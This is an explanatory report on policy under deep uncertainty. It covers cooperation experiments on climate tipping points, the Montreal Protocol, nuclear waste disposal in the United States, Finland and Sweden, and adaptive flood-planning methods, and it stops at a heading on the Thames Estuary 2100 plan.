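| Range of possible thresholds | Width | Buyer's net gain from one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145–155 | 10 | +€0.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | 20 | −€0.20 | 0% |
| 135–165 | 30 | −€0.45 | 0% |
| 100–200 | 100 | −€0.80 | 0% |

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, whoever buys the 150th saves €15. If the group has exactly 150, nobody gains by holding back an expensive chip.

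In every version, the group as a whole would gain from buying more chips. Even with the widest range, which brings back the ten-country problem, the ten players would be certain to avoid the loss if they bought every chip on sale, and each would go home with €30. If nobody bought any, each would go home with €16.

A narrow range makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. A player who expects the others to stop at 120 gains nothing by buying another expensive chip, because the group will miss the threshold anyway. This may be why six of the ten groups with a range of 145 to 155 failed, although they came fairly close. Given what each group bought, its chance of reaching a threshold drawn from that range averaged about 75 per cent.

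The cut-off of about 16 also depends on the prices Barrett and Dannenberg chose. If the disaster had cost each player €30 instead of €15, giving would have paid with any range narrower than about 32. So the experiment can't show how precisely scientists would have to locate a real tipping point. In an earlier experiment (2012), they found that groups still cooperated when they knew the threshold but not how large the loss would be.

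### Does a warning help?

Scientists might be able to narrow the range as a tipping point gets closer, for example by detecting that an ice sheet recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a warning would help groups that had already been playing under wide uncertainty.

Researchers recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and divided them into groups of six. Each player started with $40 and in each of ten rounds paid $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, every player in the group lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of those thirty groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132.

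| What the group knew | Average paid in | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| Wide range throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning ($84–156) | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning ($108–132) | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The last column takes into account that a group that pays in $120 is safe if the threshold is known to be $120, but has only an even chance of being safe if the threshold could be above or below that.

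The difference between 90 and 30 per cent was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but the differences between 30 and 40 per cent and between 30 and 70 per cent (*p* = 0.18) were not. The narrow warning significantly increased payments in the last five rounds, but the experiment did not establish that it saved more groups. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment probably would have. There were only ten groups of each kind, and three succeeded without a warning, so nine would have had to succeed with the narrow warning for the difference to be statistically significant.

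The significant result also needs some care because participants were not assigned purely at random. The groups that knew the threshold played after the others had finished. This is less worrying because an earlier study with the same two versions of the game found a similar difference.

The 30 per cent is also a misleading measure of failed cooperation, because the groups did nearly as well as they could have. The threshold could be anywhere up to $240, so a group could be certain of safety only by paying in everything it had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group acting purely in its joint interest would have stopped at about $107, which gives a 44 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The real groups paid in $101, about nine times the $11 that the theory predicts for selfish players, and had a 42 per cent chance. Barrett and Dannenberg's game is a cleaner test of cooperation,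 because its groups could afford complete safety and still didn't buy it.

The groups with the narrow warning could also afford safety. If each player had paid $22, the account would have reached $132 and everyone would have kept $18. Paying $20 each would have left them with $20 or $2 with equal probability, an average of $11. Only two of the ten groups reached $132. The average of $124 is almost exactly where the theory predicts selfish players would stop, so the warning seems to have raised contributions to a point where each player was content to let someone else pay the last few dollars.

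Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that scientists might need to locate a tipping point to within 10 to 30 per cent of its value, but the two experiments gave different results at 10 per cent. In the Australian experiment, the narrow warning put the threshold within 10 per cent either side of $120. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, every group that faced a similar range, 135 to 165, failed. Repeated rounds may have helped the Australian players, who could see whether the others were keeping their word, but the payoffs also differed.

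### What the games leave out

The players who faced a range knew that every value in it was equally likely, which is risk in Knight's sense. Climate negotiators do not know the odds. Dannenberg and other colleagues reported in 2015 that groups did particularly badly when they did not know the probabilities, so experiments with known odds may understate the harm done by deep uncertainty.

The range of possible thresholds is also wide for the real climate. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that the danger point for the large ice sheets lies somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The concentration is already above 420.

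In other respects the games may be too pessimistic. In reality, each tenth of a degree of warming does some damage whether or not it crosses a threshold, so governments have reasons to cut emissions even if they don't know where a threshold lies. They may also have the domestic reasons to act that Aklin and Mildenberger described, which the players in the games did not have.

Under uncertainty, players in Hurlstone's experiment pledged less than they thought the group needed, then paid less than they had pledged. Countries in the Paris Agreement also pledge too little and deliver less than they pledge, but the first gap is much larger. UNEP's warming projections for pledges and for current policies differ by only 0.2°C, while the pledges would take the world well past 2°C. Closer reporting on whether countries keep their pledges would do little about pledges that are too small. Barrett and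 Dannenberg tested a review process in 2016 and found that it affected targets and pledges more than it affected actual payments.

All the players described so far had equal wealth. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) gave two "rich" players £30 each and four "poor" players £10 each. The six had to agree on how much each would give up to bring their total down to £60, a target that became stricter if they delayed. In the groups that agreed within two rounds, an average of 1.7 of the two rich players had first asked to keep no more than 60 per cent of their money, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. The number of poor players who did the same made no significant difference.

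Part of this result is arithmetic, because the rich players held 60 per cent of the money and so their demands had the most influence on whether the group met its target. That is a reason for caution in applying the result to the United States. Gosnell and Tavoni also let the rich players, the poor players or both make binding deals among themselves first, and found no conclusive evidence that this helped the whole group to agree.

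The experiment also leaves out the way prices can fall as more people buy, which may matter more than any of these other omissions. An expensive chip cost €1 however many people had already bought one. Solar panels have become about 90 per cent cheaper since 2010, largely because governments and companies kept buying them.

### Cooperation without an agreed threshold

Charles Sabel and David Victor argue in *Fixing the Climate* (2022) that governments can begin before they agree on a threshold or on how to divide the work. Sabel and Victor are more concerned with uncertainty about solutions. Nobody knows in advance what it will cost to make steel or run ships without emissions, or which methods will work. Diplomats who don't know what their countries can deliver will promise only what they already expected to do.

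Sabel and Victor would start with a few willing governments and companies, which set a provisional goal for one industry. Regulators and companies try out ways of meeting it, compare their results and revise the goal as they learn. Companies that refuse to take part must face a penalty severe enough that they would rather experiment. This resembles Lindblom's small steps, but adds a distant goal and the threat of a penalty.

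Their main case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but had not firmly established its cause when governments signed the treaty. The negotiators did not know what level of CFCs would be safe. They agreed to halve consumption in industrial countries by the end of the 1990s and to review that figure regularly.

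They also set up panels of experts, many of them engineers from the companies that used the chemicals, to look for substitutes in each industry. Electronics manufacturers had thought they could not clean circuit boards without one type of CFC. Within a few years they had switched to water-based cleaners, a solvent made from citrus peel, or methods of soldering that needed no cleaning. As the panels reported these successes, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end consumption in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. A country that still needed a banned chemical for a use such as asthma inhalers had to apply for an exemption and show that it had no good alternative.

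Barrett instead attributes the treaty's success to its trade restrictions, and Hurlstone and colleagues follow him. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Once most countries had joined, the rest stood to lose more by staying out than by joining. On this account, the treaty replaced an uncertain threat from nature with the certain threat of trade restrictions.

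The two explanations are compatible, since Sabel and Victor also want a penalty for those who refuse. Money mattered too, because China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for their switch. A single treaty had all these features, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The ozone problem may also have been easier from the start. Cass Sunstein's "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007) reports American government estimates from the 1980s that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. The estimated benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The estimates are rough, but the gap is so large that the United States, the biggest producer of CFCs, had good reason to act alone.

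### How far the ozone model fits carbon dioxide

Diplomats have tried to copy the ozone treaty before. Issues in Science and Technology quotes the social scientist Steve Rayner's view that the UN climate treaties borrowed from the ozone and nuclear weapons regimes, among others. Sabel and Victor think the diplomats copied the wrong parts of the ozone treaty, taking the targets and timetables but leaving out the industry panels that had made it possible to tighten them.

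The full Montreal Protocol model has worked for one group of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons. They replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly. Governments added them to the protocol in 2016, and the US Senate approved the change in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies supported it, partly because they expected to sell the next generation of substitutes.

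Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to control than CFCs. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and most of them could also make the replacements. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and the owner of a coal mine has no comparable substitute to sell. Sabel and Victor would reply that this difficulty is why they recommend dealing with one industry at a time, since few companies make large ships or run steelworks.

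The electricity industry gives Sabel and Victor's argument some support. Since the Paris Agreement, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than expected, according to IIASA, and it is the only area of climate action on track for 2030. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years without agreeing on a danger threshold, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply. This shows that countries can make progress without knowing the threshold. It is weaker evidence for Sabel and Victor's method, because most of the growth came through national subsidies and competition between factories, with little of the joint review they recommend.

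Cheap replacements have also displaced fossil fuels less than they displaced CFCs. World emissions have grown by about 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, about half the earlier rate, but they have not clearly begun to fall. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, 63 countries cut their emissions over the decade, by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs, by 7.2 billion. The Montreal Protocol set a date after which companies could no longer sell CFCs, but governments have no such date for coal, oil or gas.

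At the first global stocktake, countries accepted the aim of transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, the European Union insisted that the main political text refer to this transition, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the talks ended without agreement on that text. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network, blames the EU for pushing many developing countries beyond what they could accept. Countries also failed to agree on guidance about the features of national pledges. The UN climate talks proceed by consensus. In contrast, two thirds of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers, although they have always reached agreement without a vote.

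A trade penalty would also be harder to design for carbon than for CFCs. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest tariffs on countries that do too little about their emissions. Customs officers can identify a shipment of CFCs, but making almost any traded good emits carbon. The EU has begun with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries at Antalya were unhappy that the proposed text did not deal adequately with such measures. The EU imposed its charge on its own, whereas countries that joined the Montreal Protocol accepted its trade rules as part of the treaty. A tariff high enough to change American policy would be expensive for the countries that imposed it.

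Sabel and Victor's method needs time for failed trials, during which carbon dioxide accumulates. At current rates, the world emits about 200 billion tonnes every five years, which raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. Waiting for scientists to locate the danger threshold would also take time, so this delay is a poor reason to prefer a treaty based on a threshold. But a failed experiment still allows more warming, even if the country can then try something else. UNEP's remaining path back to 1.5°C already requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to eight years of present emissions, and UNEP is uncertain whether this can be done.

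## Nuclear waste in the United States, Finland and Sweden

Spent nuclear fuel just out of a reactor would give an unshielded bystander a fatal dose of radiation within minutes. Most of the radiation fades within a few centuries, but plutonium-239 takes 24,100 years to lose half its radioactivity. *Governing Long-Term Risks in Radioactive Waste Management* (Lehtonen, 2014) puts the required isolation period at up to 100,000 years.

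Most governments with spent fuel plan to bury it in a geological repository hundreds of metres underground. The US Congress chose a site in 1987, but the government has since abandoned it. Finland licensed a repository in October 2026, and Sweden is building one.

### Arguing for safety over 100,000 years

Engineers can test a metal canister for a few decades, but a repository in Finland will probably have to withstand another ice age. A developer therefore submits a safety case, which combines laboratory tests, computer models of rock and groundwater, and evidence from nature. For example, lumps of natural copper have survived in some rocks for hundreds of millions of years, which is one reason Finland and Sweden chose copper for their canisters.

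In the Finnish design, workers will seal the fuel in canisters of iron and copper and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). They will pack each canister in clay, which swells when wet and slows the movement of water. If one barrier fails, the others should still hold back most of the radioactive material.

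Finnish regulators also set different limits for different periods. For the first several thousand years, the developer must show that the radiation dose to people living nearby would stay below a limit. After that, the limit applies to the amount of radioactive material that escapes from the rock. Nobody can predict what people will eat or where they will dig wells in 50,000 years, but geologists have at least some basis for predicting how the rock will behave. Changing the limit is a sensible response to this uncertainty, though the supporting models still extrapolate far beyond any experiment.

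### Institutional constancy

People have to guard the fuel for decades before they can bury it, and then spend decades more filling the repository. LaPorte and Keller (1996), in *Assuring institutional constancy*, examined what this requires of an organisation. They defined institutional constancy as faithfully keeping a commitment, so that people later get the results the organisation's leaders promised. They thought the American public increasingly demanded this of anyone who ran a hazardous system.

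Some of their conditions concern steadiness of purpose:

- The organisation has a formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement.
- Its leaders commit themselves to that goal in public.
- Its staff have norms that carry the commitment from one generation to the next.
- Regulators and public watchdogs press it to keep its word.

The others concern the capacity to carry out that purpose:

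- The organisation has the administrative and technical skill to do the work, and it rewards staff who do it.
- It spends enough on passing knowledge to successors.
- It has the analysts and money to study how its decisions will affect the future.
- It can detect failures early and correct them.

These are plausible requirements, but LaPorte and Keller could not derive them from organisations that had managed nuclear waste for centuries, because none exist. The conditions can also conflict, since an organisation that is very loyal to its plan may be slow to admit a fault in it. This makes the last condition and the outside watchdogs important.

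### The United States

#### Choosing Yucca Mountain

Congress made disposal a federal task in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Utilities would pay 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and the Department of Energy would start collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The department was to compare sites in several states and later look for a second repository, which most people expected to be in the East. Until the second opened, the first could hold no more than 70,000 tonnes. A state could veto a site, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the veto.

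In 1986 the Department of Energy scored five possible sites with a formal decision analysis. Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert, came first, and Hanford, in Washington state, came last. The department still named Hanford one of three finalists, along with Yucca Mountain and a site in Texas. It also suspended the search in the East, where opposition had been fierce. Both decisions made the comparison look political.

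In December 1987, Congress ended the comparison of three sites by ordering the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. Studying all three would have cost billions of dollars, which was a reasonable ground for narrowing the list early. But the other two sites were in Texas, the home state of the Speaker of the House, and Washington, the home state of the majority leader. Nevada had two House members and no nuclear power plants, and opponents called the law the "Screw Nevada bill".

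The 1998 deadline passed without a repository. Utilities sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves, and courts held that the Department of Energy had broken its contracts. By 2024 the government had paid about $11 billion in damages and expected to owe tens of billions more. The money comes from a permanent fund for claims against the government, so Congress never has to vote on the payments. In 2002 President George W. Bush approved the Yucca Mountain site in Nevada, the state's governor vetoed it, and Congress overruled the veto.

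#### The 10,000-year standard

EPA had meanwhile written a safety standard for Yucca Mountain that limited a nearby resident's dose to 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what the average American receives from natural sources. The standard applied for 10,000 years, after which about three quarters of the original plutonium-239 would remain.

Congress had told EPA in 1992 to base the standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's panel found no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years. It expected the site's geology to stay stable for about a million years and thought analysts could assess the site over that period. It also thought the highest doses might come long after 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because EPA had not followed this advice.

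The judges enforced Congress's decision about whose advice counted. They did not choose a period, which would have been beyond their ability. EPA had an argument too, since a dose calculated for the year 500,000 depends on guesses about people who may not exist, and the panel had accepted that the choice of period was partly a matter of policy. In 2008 EPA kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem for the rest of the million years, a more than sixfold increase that science alone can't justify.

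#### The halt in 2010

The department applied for a construction licence in 2008. It calculated that the average dose would peak at about 2 millirem a year during the million years. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. The energy secretary, Steven Chu, said that the site was not a workable option, but did not say that it was unsafe. Nevada's Harry Reid, who had fought the project since the 1980s, led the Senate at the time.

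A court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear sites, to continue its review of Yucca Mountain with its remaining money. In early 2015 the commission's staff completed a report that found the design met the safety requirements, although the government still lacked the necessary land and water rights. The commission never ruled on Nevada's hundreds of technical objections. The government had spent about $15 billion on the site. Patteson (2026), in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, describes it as uncompleted and abandoned.

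Utilities stopped paying the fee in 2014, after a court found that the department could not justify it without a plan for disposal. The Nuclear Waste Fund still held tens of billions of dollars, but the department could spend the money only if Congress voted each year to release it.

#### Private storage and present policy

Two companies tried to store spent fuel above ground in Texas and New Mexico until a repository opened. The commission licensed the Texas site in 2021, but a federal appeals court ruled that it had no power to do so. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). It held that the state and a local landowner could not challenge the licence in court because they had not been parties to the commission's proceeding. The justices did not decide whether federal law allows private storage away from reactors. Both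 states had passed laws against such sites and still opposed them after the ruling, and the New Mexico company gave up its project later in 2025.

The United States has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel at nearly 75 sites, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). Yucca Mountain could not legally have taken all of it even if the Department of Energy had finished the repository. Today's reactors will bring the total to about 180,000 tonnes by the time they retire.

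The Trump administration is looking for states that will volunteer to host nuclear campuses, which could combine fuel factories, reactors and the final disposal of used fuel. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts. The department had received 28 applications from 26 states, and it suggested that the campuses could attract up to $50 billion of investment. The five states agreed to accept waste from around the country in return for federal help, according to KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026).

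On 1 December the Department of Energy moved three of the candidate states closer to hosting nuclear energy campuses (KSL, *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*). Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma will now begin drafting host agreements (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). The White House also wants Congress to change the law so that the department can work with willing states, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). Nevada's senators have proposed a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) describes the bill as in line with the White House plan.

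The states have responded much more warmly than Nevada did, but a governor's interest is weak evidence that a state's support will last. The governors of Tennessee and Oklahoma reach their term limits in January 2027. Utah's proposed site is in Tooele County, where the state spent years fighting a plan by a Native American tribe and a group of utilities to store spent fuel. The 1987 law also created a federal negotiator to find a willing host, and the office closed in 1995 without an agreement. The new offer is larger because it includes industries that a state may want anyway, so a state could accept the factories and later resist the repository.

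### Finland

In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for the nuclear companies to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal around 2020. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a repository needs a decision in principle from the government, which parliament must approve. The government cannot make that decision if the host municipality objects. Reactor owners pay into a state-run fund, which must cover the future cost of dealing with the waste they have already produced.

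One of Finland's two nuclear companies had been sending its spent fuel to Russia. Parliament banned exports of nuclear waste in 1994, and the companies set up Posiva the next year to build a joint repository. Posiva studied four sites in detail and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. The municipal council agreed by 20 votes to 7, and parliament approved the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

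Eurajoki's consent was partly the result of a bargain. The council had opposed a repository but changed its position as it came to depend on tax revenue from the nuclear industry. Posiva also agreed to lease a manor house from the municipality and help finance a new home for the elderly.

Posiva began digging in 2004 and received its operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The government had asked STUK, the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety regulator, for an opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). STUK published a favourable assessment in August 2026. Xinhua reports that STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since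 2000.

The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva must review the repository's safety and update its long-term safety case within ten years. It plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year and to close the repository in the 2120s, when responsibility will pass to the state. Posiva must preserve the records that the state will need.

Finland has not yet buried any spent fuel. According to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026), disposal should begin in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has given no date, and STUK must still inspect the plant. Finland is therefore at least six years behind its 1983 timetable. The project is due to take more than 140 years, and only about 40 have passed.

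### Sweden

A 1977 Swedish law barred companies from fuelling new reactors until they could show how to dispose of the waste safely. The industry responded with the copper, clay and bedrock design that Finland later adopted. The reactor owners' joint company, SKB, then tried drilling test holes around the country, but local protesters stopped much of the work.

In 1992 SKB changed its approach and asked municipalities to volunteer for preliminary studies. Two remote northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, agreed, but their residents voted in referendums against going further, and SKB left. It then concentrated on places with or near nuclear plants. By 2002 it was studying the rock at two sites, in Oskarshamn and Östhammar. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, because the rock there is drier and has fewer fractures. Oskarshamn will get the plant that seals the canisters, and the two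 municipalities agreed that Oskarshamn would receive three quarters of a local development package worth up to 2 billion kronor.

SKB applied for permission in 2011 and waited eleven years for approval. Some researchers had reported that copper can corrode even in water without oxygen, and in 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without better evidence about the canisters. The radiation safety regulator was more confident. SKB submitted further work, Östhammar's council voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved the project in January 2022. According to Joule Post, construction at Forsmark began in January 2025. SKB expects to start disposal in the 2030s.

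The Swedish waste fund also pays municipalities and environmental groups to examine SKB's plans. The groups used some of this money to make the corrosion argument in court. They are the kind of external watchdogs that LaPorte and Keller wanted, though their scrutiny delayed SKB by several years.

### Which differences explain the results

| | United States | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Department of Energy | Company owned by reactor owners | Company owned by reactor owners |
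| Who pays | Utilities until 2014; taxpayers pay damages | Reactor owners, through a state fund | Reactor owners, through a state fund |
| Local veto | State may object; Congress can overrule it | Municipality, with no override | Municipality; the government can overrule it in exceptional cases |
| Order of steps | Site by law, then safety standard and design | Method, site studies, local consent, parliament | Method, volunteers, site studies, local consent, government |
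| Site chosen | 1987 | 1999 | 2009 |
| Position in December 2026 | No repository; three states in talks | Licensed, not yet operating | Under construction |

The local veto probably mattered a great deal. Nevada had no way to refuse, so it fought the project in Congress and the courts for more than twenty years. In Sweden, Storuman and Malå could refuse, and SKB lost only a few years on them. But a veto doesn't make a municipality willing to take the waste. Eurajoki and Östhammar both had reactors, jobs and tax revenue from the industry before anyone asked them to take it, and Nevada had none of these. If another country copied the Finnish veto, every municipality might use it.

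The countries also differ in who is responsible for disposal, which affects the incentive to finish it. Finnish and Swedish reactor owners have to pay for disposal and can't hand the job to anyone else. In the United States, utilities can sue the government when it is late, and the damages come from a fund that no member of Congress has to defend. Delay is expensive for taxpayers, but almost no politician has lost a seat over it. Congress also had to approve the American programme's money every year, whereas the Nordic companies could plan around a fund reserved for disposal.

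The size of the United States is a poor explanation. Its present reactors are expected to produce 180,000 tonnes of waste, or about half a kilogram per person, while Finland's 6,500 tonnes come to more than a kilogram per person. A large country also has more places to look for suitable rock.

The federal structure of the United States explains more of the difference. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, supported the project for many years while the state of Nevada opposed it. Finland and Sweden have no state government between the municipality and the national government, so a developer needs the consent of fewer authorities. But federal countries can still find sites for nuclear waste. In New Mexico, the US government has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons production in a deep salt bed since 1999, with strong support from the nearby town of Carlsbad. Canada, also a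 federation, chose a site for spent fuel in 2024 after a nearby town and a First Nation both agreed. In Britain, which is not a federation, a county council blocked a search for a site in 2013, although two of the county's districts supported it.

Better knowledge doesn't explain the difference. All three countries had to make predictions over far longer periods than they could test, and the United States stopped without finding that its site was unsafe. Short-termism among elected politicians doesn't fully explain it either, because the Nordic countries also hold regular elections. Sweden's parties fought over nuclear power for decades. A 1980 referendum led to a decision to phase it out, which parliament later reversed, but SKB's waste programme continued through both changes in energy policy.

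Trust is harder to assess. Posiva's chief executive told World Nuclear News that a stable society was a prerequisite for the licence, and surveys regularly find that people trust government more in the Nordic countries than in the United States. But a fair procedure may have produced some of that trust. Finland and Sweden used the same design and have similar political cultures, so their two successes provide little more evidence than one would. The American failure has so many possible causes that removing one of them might not have saved the project.

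### Should later generations be able to change the decision?

Specialists use "reversibility" to mean being able to reverse earlier decisions as a repository develops, and "retrievability" to mean being able to take the waste out again. France requires its planned repository to be reversible for at least a century. Lehtonen treats reversibility and passing knowledge between generations as central to governing the waste.

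People who want to keep the waste within reach argue that the present generation may have made a mistake. Later engineers might find a fault in the canisters, invent a better treatment or want the uranium that remains in the fuel. They can point to Germany, where workers put about 126,000 drums of waste less radioactive than spent fuel in an old salt mine called Asse between 1967 and 1978, tipping many of them in. Water has since leaked into the mine, and the government now plans to spend billions of euros getting the drums out.

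People who want to seal the waste reply that an open repository needs someone to guard it, pump out water and eventually pay to close it. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station and its fuel store since 2022, which few people would have predicted when the store opened in 2001. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) considered a related problem at 144 old weapons sites, more than 100 of which would need long-term care after clean-up. The council advised planners to assume that many of the barriers and controls would eventually fail.

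Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a society permanently loses the ability to look after an open repository. The chance that it can still do so after *n* years is 0.999^*n*, or about 90 per cent after a century, 37 per cent after 1,000 years and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. On these figures, permanent guarding would almost certainly fail, but a century of it might be worthwhile. Suppose also that a century of monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a serious, repairable fault. Since the chance of abandonment over that century is about 10 per cent, keeping the repository open is worth the risk only if a sealed, faulty repository would do at least roughly twice as much harm as an abandoned open one.

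Nobody knows any of those numbers, and people who disagree about them tend to trust different things. Those who favour retrieval usually trust future governments more than present geology, while those who favour sealing usually trust the geology more. The choice also involves fairness, because an open repository gives later generations a say but leaves them the work and expense of managing a hazard they did not create.

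The American plan for Yucca Mountain relied on future institutions more than its supporters usually admitted. The Department of Energy intended to keep the tunnels open for about a century and then install thousands of titanium shields to keep dripping water off the waste canisters. Its safety calculations assumed that a 22nd-century government would buy and install the shields, and Nevada objected that nobody could guarantee this.

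Posiva plans to make the decision in stages. Its workers will surround each canister with clay and backfill each tunnel once its canisters are in place, while the rest of the repository stays open until the 2120s. If the first safety review finds a fault in the canisters, Posiva can change the ones it has not yet buried. But at 60 canisters a year, up to 600 could be underground after ten years, and digging them up would be slow and expensive.

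## Flood planning in London and the Netherlands

Posiva will probably never find out how its canisters perform over thousands of years. Flood planners get feedback much sooner, because tide gauges record how fast the sea is rising. In London and the Netherlands, officials accepted that nobody could predict the sea level of 2100 and wrote plans they could change as measurements came in. Analysts have developed two main methods for writing such plans.

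### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making grew out of work by Lempert and his colleagues at RAND. Analysts take a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it fails.

Suppose a coastal town proposes to raise its sea wall by 60 centimetres. The analysts and the town first agree on what counts as failure, such as average flood damage of more than £5 million a year. They then list what they can't predict, including the rise in sea level, the strength of storms and the number of homes behind the wall. They use a computer model to test the wall under 1,000 combinations of these conditions, and the wall fails in 300.

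The analysts next use a search program to find what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. In 280 of the futures, the sea rises by more than 70 centimetres and the number of homes grows by more than a fifth. The wall fails in 250 of those, or 89 per cent, and these 250 make up 83 per cent of all the failures. Storm strength makes little difference, so the town does not need to agree on it. Unlike the IEA's modellers, who choose their scenarios before they run their model, these analysts get their scenarios from the results.

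The town then revises its plan, perhaps by laying wider foundations so that a later council can add another 50 centimetres, and by banning new building in the lowest streets. The analysts test the new plan against the same futures, and the town keeps revising until it is willing to accept the failures that remain. Lempert calls this exchange "deliberation with analysis".

Analysts usually bring in probabilities only at the end, if at all. If the wider foundations cost an extra £10 million and would save £100 million in the bad futures, they are worth building when the chance of a bad future is above 10 per cent. Two experts who put that chance at 20 and 40 per cent can both support them. But the method can't reveal a danger that nobody put into the model.

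The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supply in the western states, used Robust Decision Making with seven states to plan for shortages on the Colorado River. Costa Rica used the same method to test its pledge under the Paris Agreement.

### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways is mainly a method for deciding when to act. Planners first identify the conditions under which each measure would no longer work, which they call its adaptation tipping point. They use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. Then they map which measures could follow, and which choices now would rule out others later. Finally, they choose a trigger that comes early enough before each tipping point to prepare the next measure.

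Suppose the town's current wall will work until the sea is 50 centimetres higher than today, and a new barrier would take 30 years to plan and build.

| Sea-level rise per year | Wall becomes too low | Latest start on the barrier | Rise by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | Year 125 | Year 95 | 38 cm |
| 10 mm | Year 50 | Year 20 | 20 cm |

If the town waits for a rise of 38 centimetres and the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, it will start building in year 38 and finish 18 years too late. If it starts building at 20 centimetres and the sea is rising by 4 millimetres a year, the barrier will be ready 45 years before anyone needs it. A trigger that combines the level with the rate of rise would do better, but the rate can change after construction begins.

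### How far the IPCC has adopted these methods

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expressed confidence that research would reduce the uncertainties in climate forecasts. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* traces how the panel's approach changed. In 2001 the panel described climate policy as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and discussed Robust Decision Making. It introduced adaptation pathways in its fifth round of reports, completed in 2014, and first defined deep uncertainty in its sixth.

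The IPCC's sixth round also made the sea-level projections more useful to planners. Projections usually give the range of possible sea levels for a given year. The IPCC added the range of years in which the sea might reach a given level, which planners need in order to judge how long a wall of fixed height will be adequate. It also published figures that include a rapid loss of polar ice, although scientists have low confidence in them.

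The IPCC has used these methods less in its work on cutting emissions. For its 2022 report on the subject, it assessed more than 1,200 scenarios but chose a few illustrative ones by expert judgement, without the statistical tools of scenario discovery.

The IPCC has expressed high confidence that methods for deep uncertainty are helping people make timely decisions that avoid foreseeable harm. Most of the article's authors helped write IPCC reports, and some, including Lempert, developed the methods, so they are not neutral judges of the methods' value. The IPCC only assesses research, and governments decide whether to use it.

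### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

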